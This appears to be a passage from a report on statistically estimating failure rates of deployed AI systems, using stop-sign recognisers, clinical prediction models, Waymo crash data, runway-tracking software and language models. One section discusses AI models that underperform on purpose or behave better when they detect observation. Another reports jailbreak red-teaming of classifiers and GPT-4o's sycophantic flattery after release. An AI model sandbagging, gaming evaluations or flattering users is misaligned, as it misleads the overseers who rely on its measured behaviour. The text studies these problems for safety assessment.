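The right answer may also arrive late or never. If a model predicts death within six months, the developer has to wait six months to check each prediction. If patients arrive at a steady rate, only half of a year's predictions have a known outcome at the end of the year. Dividing the known failures by all the predictions would halve the calculated failure rate, so the developer should count only the cases whose waiting period is over. Hospitals can sometimes get substitute answers sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology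 reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. But the extracted diagnoses can be wrong.

Logs may cover only part of a system's operation. NHTSA warns that many cars with driver assistance have a limited ability to record crashes or transmit the data, so the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) cites an investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from investigators after a month. Software logs can have similar gaps. In an experiment by Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, an AI agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that ran many operations at once, and the logs recorded each batch as a single call.

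Finally, operators may have reasons not to report. A company's crash record affects its reputation and permits, and if it has to report only the crashes it knows about, it can report fewer by collecting less data. Consumer Reports therefore proposes that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles have a duty to identify and report incidents.

Records can also contain duplicates. NHTSA notes that several reports of one crash may count as several crashes if nobody can match them. Duplicate failures are less dangerous than duplicate exposure because they only make an upper bound on the failure rate too high.

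### Random checks of unflagged operation

The developer can estimate how many misses the monitor overlooked by having people check a random sample of unflagged signs. If they check 3,000 and find no misses, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 3.00/3,000, or 0.001 misses per unflagged sign.

Suppose the fleet passed 500,000 signs, the monitor flagged 5,000 of them, and analysts confirmed 50 of the flags as real misses. The other 99% of signs had no flag, so

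undetected misses per sign ≤ 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

which is about half the target. Adding the 50 confirmed misses gives at most 0.0011 misses of any kind per sign over the recorded period.

Unlike the earlier bound from flagged failures, this calculation doesn't need a detection rate, and it gives a lower bound on it. There could be up to 494 misses among the 495,000 unflagged signs, so the monitor caught at least 50 out of 544, or 9%. The claim can therefore hold even if nobody has shown that the monitor works well. If the check finds one miss, the bound on undetected misses rises to 0.0016, which still meets the target. If it finds two, the bound is 0.0021 and the claim fails. At 99.99% confidence, the developer needs about 4,560 checks without a miss.

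The sample must come from a list of signs that doesn't depend on the recogniser, such as a map, because the recogniser's own log of detected signs omits any sign it missed. Without a map, if one image in 500 shows a sign, people would have to look through about 1.5 million random images to find 3,000 signs.

The sample also excludes drives that never reached the log. If the fleet lost the data for 1% of its signs, the worst-case assumption that all of them were undetected misses adds 0.01 to the rate, five times the target. The developer must either lose far less data or show that the lost drives were like the others. That similarity is doubtful if, for example, the recorder fails in extreme cold.

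### Mistakes by the people who check

The bound assumes the checkers notice every miss. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a bound of 0.002 instead of 0.001.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when AI judges grade clinical text, reviewers check a random sample of unflagged cases without seeing the judge's verdict. It cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. A reviewer who knows that the monitor raised no alarm may likewise look less carefully.

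Using another AI system as the checker is cheaper but can miss the errors that matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI judges did little better than chance at distinguishing complete clinical notes from copies with a fact removed. A clean review by such a judge would provide almost no evidence that a note included all the necessary information, such as an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

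A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. Suppose that out of 100 notes, a judge passes five unsafe ones and wrongly rejects five safe ones. It agrees with the clinicians on the other 90. If 50 of the notes were unsafe, the judge caught 90% of them, but if only five were unsafe, it caught none.

### Checking suspicious cases more often

Most unflagged signs are easy, so a random sample would consist mostly of signs that the recogniser rarely misses. Suppose 5% of the unflagged signs are suspicious, for example because of snow, and the recogniser missed 1.6% of these and 0.021% of the others. The overall miss rate is then about 0.1%. The developer can check 1,000 suspicious signs and 2,000 others, then weight each group's miss rate by its share of all unflagged signs, as with a test set that contains too many difficult cases.

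The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.00037, compared with 0.00058 for 3,000 purely random checks. A purely random sample would need about 7,400 signs to be as precise, so checking suspicious signs more often reduces the number of checks needed by more than half.

But this saving applies to estimating a rate when there are misses to find. If the checks find no misses in either group, the upper bound is higher than a random sample would give. All the misses could be among the ordinary signs, of which people checked only 2,000, so the bound is 0.95 × 3.00/2,000, or 0.0014 instead of 0.001. A developer who expects to find no misses and wants the lowest bound should therefore sample at random, while one who wants to find and fix the remaining misses should favour the suspicious signs. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing random and high-risk samples separately, which avoids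 confusing the two purposes.

### Comparing two monitors

A second monitor offers another way to estimate what the first one missed. Suppose one monitor detects 40 failures, another detects 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second monitor caught half of the failures that the first one found. If it also caught half of all failures, its 30 detections imply a total of

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two monitors found 50 different failures between them, and an estimated 10 or so escaped both. The estimate uses capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals and software engineers have long used to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version with a correction for small counts, which estimates the total number of failures here as (41 × 31)/21 − 1, or 59.5.

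The estimate is too low if both monitors miss the same cases. Suppose there were 100 failures, 40 of them in fog where neither monitor works. Among the other 60, the first monitor catches two thirds and the second half, independently of each other. As before, the first catches 40, the second catches 30, and 20 are caught by both, so the estimate is still 60. The usual 95% interval runs from about 50 to 70, which excludes the true total of 100. Shared blind spots are likely when both monitors depend on the same camera.

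Errors in matching the records have the opposite effect on the estimate. If the developer fails to match five of the 20 shared detections, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80.

Theodoro tested a version of the method on AI agents' actions, replaying recorded sessions while the components that forwarded two of the logs failed and restarted. A third record showed the final state of the environment, such as changed database entries. With all three, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to just under 90%. Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The outages had affected both logs at the same time, so comparing them revealed little about the actions missing from both.

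The method also failed in simulations. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly any wider than before, so a developer can't tell from the estimate whether to trust it. For the stop-sign recogniser, random checks are safer because they require no assumption about how the two monitors are related. Comparing the monitors is still useful as a warning, since failures that only one of them detected show that the other is incomplete.

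### Outcomes hidden by interventions

When a doctor responds to an alert or a monitor brakes, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. For the stop-sign recogniser, this affects claims about harm more than claims about misses. The video still shows the sign, so people can confirm the miss, but they can't observe whether a collision would have followed without the braking.

In medicine, the hidden outcome is often the one the model predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the pressure stays normal, the warning looks like a false alarm.

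The next table shows the effect for an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom get an alert. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, and treatment prevents 24 of these deteriorations.

| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among 100 patients with an alert | 40 | 16 |
| Deteriorations among 900 patients without one | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 40% | 16% |
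| Share of deteriorations with an alert | 80% | 62% |
| Share of patients without an alert who stayed well | 98.9% | 98.9% |

A predictive model looks less accurate as treatment becomes more effective. In simulations from *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), when the proportion of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the model's detection rate appeared about 40% too low and its share of correct alerts about 65% too low. A hospital might abandon a good model because of such figures.

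The last row doesn't change, because the model affects treatment only through its alerts. Random checks of cases without an alert therefore remain valid.

Ansari and colleagues correct the other figures by estimating how many deteriorations the model prevented. In the example, that is 24 among 1,000 patients, or 0.024, and a tenth of patients had an alert. The corrected share of correct alerts is

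0.16 + 0.024 / 0.10 = 0.40

The number of deteriorations that treatment prevented, 24 here, is hard to estimate. The analyst has to estimate how well the treatment works from data that include every factor influencing both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the data include them all. If the analyst put the number at 34 instead, the result would be 50%.

Another approach is to look only at untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody has altered. Most of them have low predicted risk, so their overall results are misleading. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can still detect a decline by comparing patients with the same predicted risk, if treatment decisions depend only on recorded information or if the bias from unrecorded information stays constant. In the second case, the bias cancels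 out when the hospital compares one period with another, so the hospital can tell that the model has changed, but not how accurate it is.

### Withheld alerts

The most direct remedy is to withhold a few alerts at random and record the outcomes. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated this for models that identify laboratory tests with predictable results so that doctors can skip them. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital has no results for the easiest cases. A standard accuracy score calculated from the remaining tests was up to 20% too low. Withholding 5% of the alerts and counting each of those cases twenty times recovered the true score.

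This does little harm when the worst result is an unnecessary blood test. In the example with deteriorating patients, withholding 5% of 1,000 alerts would leave 50 patients without one. About 20 of them would deteriorate, including 12 whom treatment would have saved. The hospital could then estimate the share of correct alerts, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding the model becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on it and its use becomes the standard of care. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss whether patients must consent and whether doctors are uncertain which option is better. Doctors no longer have that uncertainty once a model has been shown to save lives.

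Randomisation can speed up or delay the detection of a decline. In simulations by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, a hospital used a model to decide which patients needed a follow-up appointment. Assigning appointments partly at random led to earlier detection when the model got worse at predicting outcomes with an appointment. It delayed detection when the model got worse at predicting outcomes without one, because fewer patients went without an appointment than under normal use.

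### Silent operation and simulated replay

In silent operation, the medical counterpart of shadow mode, the model runs on real cases but staff don't see its output. Since the model can't influence treatment, its predictions can be compared directly with the outcomes. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend silent operation for measuring local accuracy and estimating how many alerts staff would receive. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes the same for high-risk uses of language models.

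The main drawback of a silent trial is the time it takes. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a hospital admits 20 relevant patients a day and 1% die within six months, recording 100 deaths takes 500 days of admissions plus six months of follow-up. Patients get no benefit from the model during that time. Poursoltan and colleagues add that silent operation can't show whether the model improves care, because this also depends on how staff respond. A silent trial also provides no evidence about changes after launch unless the hospital keeps some cases silent, which raises the same ethical problem as withholding alerts.

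Developers can simulate what a self-driving car would have done without an intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo did this after test drivers took over. The company simulated the path the car would have followed under the control of its software and checked whether that path would have overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. If those road users would have reacted to the different path, Waymo had to simulate their behaviour too.

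*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) suggests that replay with unchanged traffic is suitable for roughly the first second, before other drivers have time to respond. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 14 metres in that time. Replay can therefore show that a car was about to hit something directly ahead, but is much weaker evidence about a collision several seconds later. The developer should report collisions found in replay as simulated, separately from observed ones, and show how the rate changes under different assumptions about other drivers.

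### Systems that behave differently when observed

All these methods assume that checking a case doesn't change how the system handles it. A fixed stop-sign recogniser can't respond to people who review stored video a week later, but more general AI systems may notice signs that they are being tested or observed. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026) reports that UK AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but had no evidence at that time that they did so spontaneously. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

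Test results and runtime data may therefore both measure the wrong behaviour. Suppose a system detects signs of observation in 20% of the cases it handles in use, and has a failure rate of 0.0005 in those cases and 0.01 in the others. Its overall failure rate in use is then 0.2 × 0.0005 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.0081. If the system detects signs of observation in every test, the measured rate is 0.0005, and more tests only make the developer more certain of this figure. Runtime data have the same flaw if the system can tell which cases people will check.

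The developer can reduce this problem by logging all operation in the same way and randomly choosing which cases to check afterwards, so that nothing distinguishes those cases when they occur. If the logging itself affects the system's behaviour, the record still represents logged operation, so the developer should limit the claim to that and keep the logging on. Tests before release are harder to fix because they usually still differ from real use in some way. If the system might respond to that difference, the developer should give the test results little or no weight in the combined estimate, however many there are.

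## What deployed systems show in road transport, aviation, medicine and language models

The most useful public record of a deployed system comes from driverless taxis, because a crash is much harder to overlook than a missed stop sign. Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and outside researchers have checked part of its record. There is much less evidence of this kind for aircraft, hospitals and language models.

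### Waymo's crash record

Before releasing a software version, Waymo argues in a safety case that the risk is not unreasonable. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the company sets acceptance criteria for each hazard and treats them as predicted values until deployment. Waymo describes its later crash statistics as a check on this process, but it publishes the observed rates next to those of human drivers rather than its own predictions. Readers therefore can't check whether the safety case predicted the right rate, only that the taxis crash less often than people do.

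As autonomous vehicles have driven more miles, it has become possible to measure differences in more severe crashes. In 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo then published two peer-reviewed comparisons of driverless taxis with human drivers, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. In the first, the taxis' per-mile rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower. The second divided crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports.

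The next table uses Waymo's figures to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the differences the company publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson limits for those counts and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
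| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 95% (85–99%) |

Chance therefore can't explain the difference for any of these outcomes. The last row depends on only three crashes, and Waymo classifies a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. But even twenty additional serious crashes would leave the rate 60% below the benchmark.

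The figures for single cities are less reliable. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes over that distance.

These statistics also don't measure how often the cars make mistakes that harm nobody. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. That is good evidence about harm, but a taxi might still miss many stop signs and avoid crashing because of its map, its other sensors or an empty road.

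### How Waymo chose the human benchmark

Waymo compares its taxis with the average human driver on similar roads in the same places. For the human benchmark, it starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have higher crash rates.

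For injury crashes, Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, the human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

Crash rates can count either crashes or crashed vehicles, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. Using the first would make its taxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

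The average driver is a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo uses a sober and attentive driver as the standard in some pre-release tests. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A comparison with drivers of newer cars is possible, though. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

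### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. It had to use Waymo's mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to report them. Human drivers report only about half their crashes to the police, whereas driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

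Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used crash descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then left out events that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened under manual control. They answered "yes" for 80 of the remaining 736 crashes and "maybe" for 79. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

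Over about 50 million miles, the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. This interval accounts only for chance variation. The choice of what to count as a crash affects the result much more, as the next table shows.

| Driverless Waymo crashes that count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
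|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| All, including "no" | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |

The last row shows what an unadjusted count of the reports would suggest, but it is not a fair comparison. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if Teoh and colleagues had misjudged 139 of the 308 crashes they considered too minor to count. As a check, they searched the reports for signs of police involvement and found them for 16% of the "no" crashes across all companies. If 16% of Waymo's "no" crashes should have counted, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

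Pooling the four cities had little effect on the result, even though Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the benchmark only from 4.06 to 3.84, and the reduction from 68% to 67%. The reduction varies more between cities. In San Francisco it was 35%, and because that estimate is based on only 25 crashes, anything from about 4% to 58% is plausible.

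Two reasonable benchmarks for San Francisco also differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put the rate for human drivers there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts that its taxis serve. Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate in both comparisons, by 76% and 90%, but each percentage is valid only for the benchmark used to calculate it.

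Some of the results by crash type are uncertain. According to the study's summary, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars driven by people. The interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the data are also consistent with no difference. Crashes in which a Waymo ran into the car ahead were clearly rarer, with a ratio of 0.09 and an upper limit of 0.37.

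Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but they had no mileage to divide them by. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of rates. If a company's intersection crashes fall by more than its other crashes, they make up a smaller share of the total. The method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them is safer than a human driver.

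IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage reports, broken down by month, place and type of operation. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS warns that the current system can't support continuous monitoring if fleets keep growing. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo supports better reporting, and an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation had stalled in Congress by July.

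### What critics dispute

The main dispute is about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied self-driving car safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data on fatalities yet and that Waymo needs about a billion miles. Waymo agrees that it can't yet show a significant difference in deaths.

Koopman's figure is reasonable. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths in a billion miles. If Waymo recorded five or fewer deaths over that distance, this would show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 54% chance of recording so few.

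A local benchmark would make the test easier. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, which is also how Waymo counts its crashes. At this rate, a billion miles of human driving would involve 22 vehicles in fatal crashes, and a fleet with half that rate would have an 85% chance of showing that it was safer. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six, so Waymo could have had at most one vehicle in a fatal crash and still shown that it was safer.

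Koopman also notes that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor the human benchmark covers snow. A claim based on this record therefore has to exclude snow from its operating scope, along with freeways, where Waymo had too few miles for a comparison.

Popov cites the study of 56.7 million miles as an example of estimating one overall accident rate and ignoring the operating profile. The criticism is only partly fair, because Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its taxis drive. But the adjustment uses yearly averages, so it can't account for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If that is because the taxis drive more at night, adjusting the benchmark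 for time of day would make them look better.

Empty taxis also complicate the comparison. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied vehicles. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having nobody in the car to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty vehicles, and that crashes in which they deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how a passenger's risk compares with the risk in a human-driven taxi.

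A group called Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing taxis and ride-hailing cars. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, rejects the claim, and Waymo's latest figures support Miller. They show three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers would need fewer than one per 90 million miles to do better. The national rate for deaths alone is about that high, so the claim is implausible unless the group defines serious crashes differently. A comparison with professional drivers would still be useful, but Waymo says no public data set contains both those drivers' crashes and their mileage.

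The assumption that the software stays the same has received the least scrutiny. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes for each. The pooled data are fine for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but they are much weaker evidence about the version on the road today. If ten releases had each driven a tenth of the miles, a release without a serious crash would have an upper bound of 0.11 per million miles at 95% confidence, which is about half the human rate of 0.21 and ten times the pooled estimate.

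### Tracking the centre of a runway

The best-documented example in aviation combines tests and monitoring in a different way. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, is a study of software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a simple controller then steers. All the tests took place in a flight simulator, where one run down the runway takes about three minutes.

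Because the simulations are slow, a statistical model selects which conditions to test next. It concentrates on the boundary between conditions where the aircraft stays close to the centre line and those where it strays too far. The results set the limits for a runtime monitor. If the aircraft leaves the conditions where the network works well, the monitor switches to a second network or, if neither is suitable, to a conventional backup.

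In one analysis, the system performed acceptably in the morning, better around noon and badly in the afternoon. The designers had trained the network on images taken at 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. The monitor therefore permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. He and Schumann also report that performance drops after 2 p.m., so the rule appears to allow half an hour of less reliable operation.

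Another analysis simulated dirt on the camera lens. One of the two networks steered better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. The other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears in those areas.

Other rules cover the aircraft's movement. For example, the aircraft must not spend more than ten seconds near the right edge of the runway while pointing further right. At 10 metres per second and an angle of three degrees, it would drift about five metres in that time. Whether a warning after ten seconds is soon enough depends on the width of the runway and how fast the backup responds, and the study tests neither.

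Here the tests define the operating scope, and the monitor enforces it. This supports the second premise of a combined claim, that few demands fall outside the scope. But the study gives no failure rate or detection rate, and the system has no record of real operation. The simulated runs can't supply a failure rate directly either, because the model selected for difficult conditions.

The developer could run a separate test with conditions drawn at random from the expected operating profile. A test of 1,497 runs would take only about 75 hours and, if no run failed, would support an upper bound of 0.002 on the probability of failure per run at 95% confidence. The bound would apply only to the simulator, so someone would still have to show that real cameras, light and runways give similar results.

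Data from real aircraft are much scarcer. In Denney and Pai's taxiing example, the barrier that disengages the neural network succeeded in 24 of 32 flight tests. This gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 89% for its success rate, or about 11% to 43% for its failure rate.

### A sepsis warning in hospital

In medicine, the best-known comparison of this kind concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, provides a model that warns doctors about patients at risk. According to Epic's documentation, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

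*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64. The interval was so narrow that more data from Michigan would not have closed the gap.

Wong and colleagues checked every hospital stay in their study for sepsis, including those without an alert, so they could count the cases the model missed. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, a detection rate of 33% (interval about 31% to 35%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of these alerts were correct. Reviewing only the alerts would have revealed the false alarms but not the 1,709 missed cases.

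The failed premise was that the developer's results would carry over to another hospital. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, because Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria while the developer used billing codes. A hospital that used the developer's figures as a Bayesian prior at full weight would have been too confident. It would have done better to discount them heavily until it had checked them against some of its own patients.

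### Language models before and after release

People who misuse a language model search for its weak points, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how often misuse succeeds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In tests of a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions, and found none.

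If each hour were an independent trial, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours would give an upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. Anthropic then revised the filters, because the prototype refused too many harmless requests, and invited the public to attack the new version for a week. In about 3,700 hours, participants found one universal jailbreak and a second, borderline one. That rate is consistent with the bound from the first test, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from that test that no universal jailbreak existed.

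The rate of discovery is also a poor measure of harm, because one person can publish a jailbreak that thousands can then use without any effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards. A hypothetical developer estimates this effort with hired attackers and uses it in a model of how many people would give up. After release, the developer updates the estimate as new attack methods appear and responds if the risk rises too far. The example combines test results with monitoring, but it has no operating record, and the number of people who would attempt serious misuse is very hard to estimate.

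The first difficulty in testing for unwanted behaviour towards ordinary users is working out which failures to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update passed the company's standard tests and did well in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. After release, the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that it had no release test for this behaviour, so adding more cases to the existing tests would not have helped.

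OpenAI researchers later described "production evaluations", which make tests more like real use. A new model continues real conversations that users had with earlier models, and the researchers look for misbehaviour in its answers. The rate they measure is a prediction that the company can check after release. Because the requests are real, the model should also be less likely to treat them as a test. The prediction still assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old ones, which may not hold when a release adds new abilities.

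A comparison of predicted and observed failure rates is only as reliable as the monitor that counts failures after release. If a developer predicts a rate of 1% and observes 0.5%, the model may be better than expected, or the monitor may be missing half of the failures.

### What current rules ask for

Safety standards and laws increasingly require evidence from both tests and operation, but they leave the calculation to the developer.

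IEC 61508 has the most detailed rules on operating experience. It requires the experience to come from an identical system under identical conditions, and an annex links the amount of failure-free experience to the reliability a developer may claim. The calculation is the same as for a test without failures, and it assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. The annex applies to either tests or operating experience, but it doesn't explain how to combine them when they differ, or how to allow for a monitor that misses some failures.

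UL 4600 requires a safety case with safety performance indicators, but it doesn't prescribe a failure rate or a statistical method.

In Europe, UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. The UN regulation requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can use traffic statistics to decide which scenarios are foreseeable, and compare the system with a human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. The result is a pass or fail for each scenario, which does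 not by itself give a failure rate.

The EU regulation gives an indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for introducing a system to the market. Showing this rate with 95% confidence from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total. A manufacturer must therefore rely mainly on other evidence when it applies for approval, and the regulation gives no formula for combining that evidence with later data from the road.

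The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider could meet this requirement with a well-designed random sample of cases or with little more than a log of complaints, and the two would support very different claims about the failure rate.

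The US FDA lets manufacturers of medical AI describe future changes to a model in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, they can then make those changes without a new application each time. A draft from January 2025 also recommends plans for monitoring performance after release. Neither document specifies how much weight to give an old version's results when assessing a new one. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods discusses how to borrow from earlier data, but it is about clinical trials of drugs and biological products.
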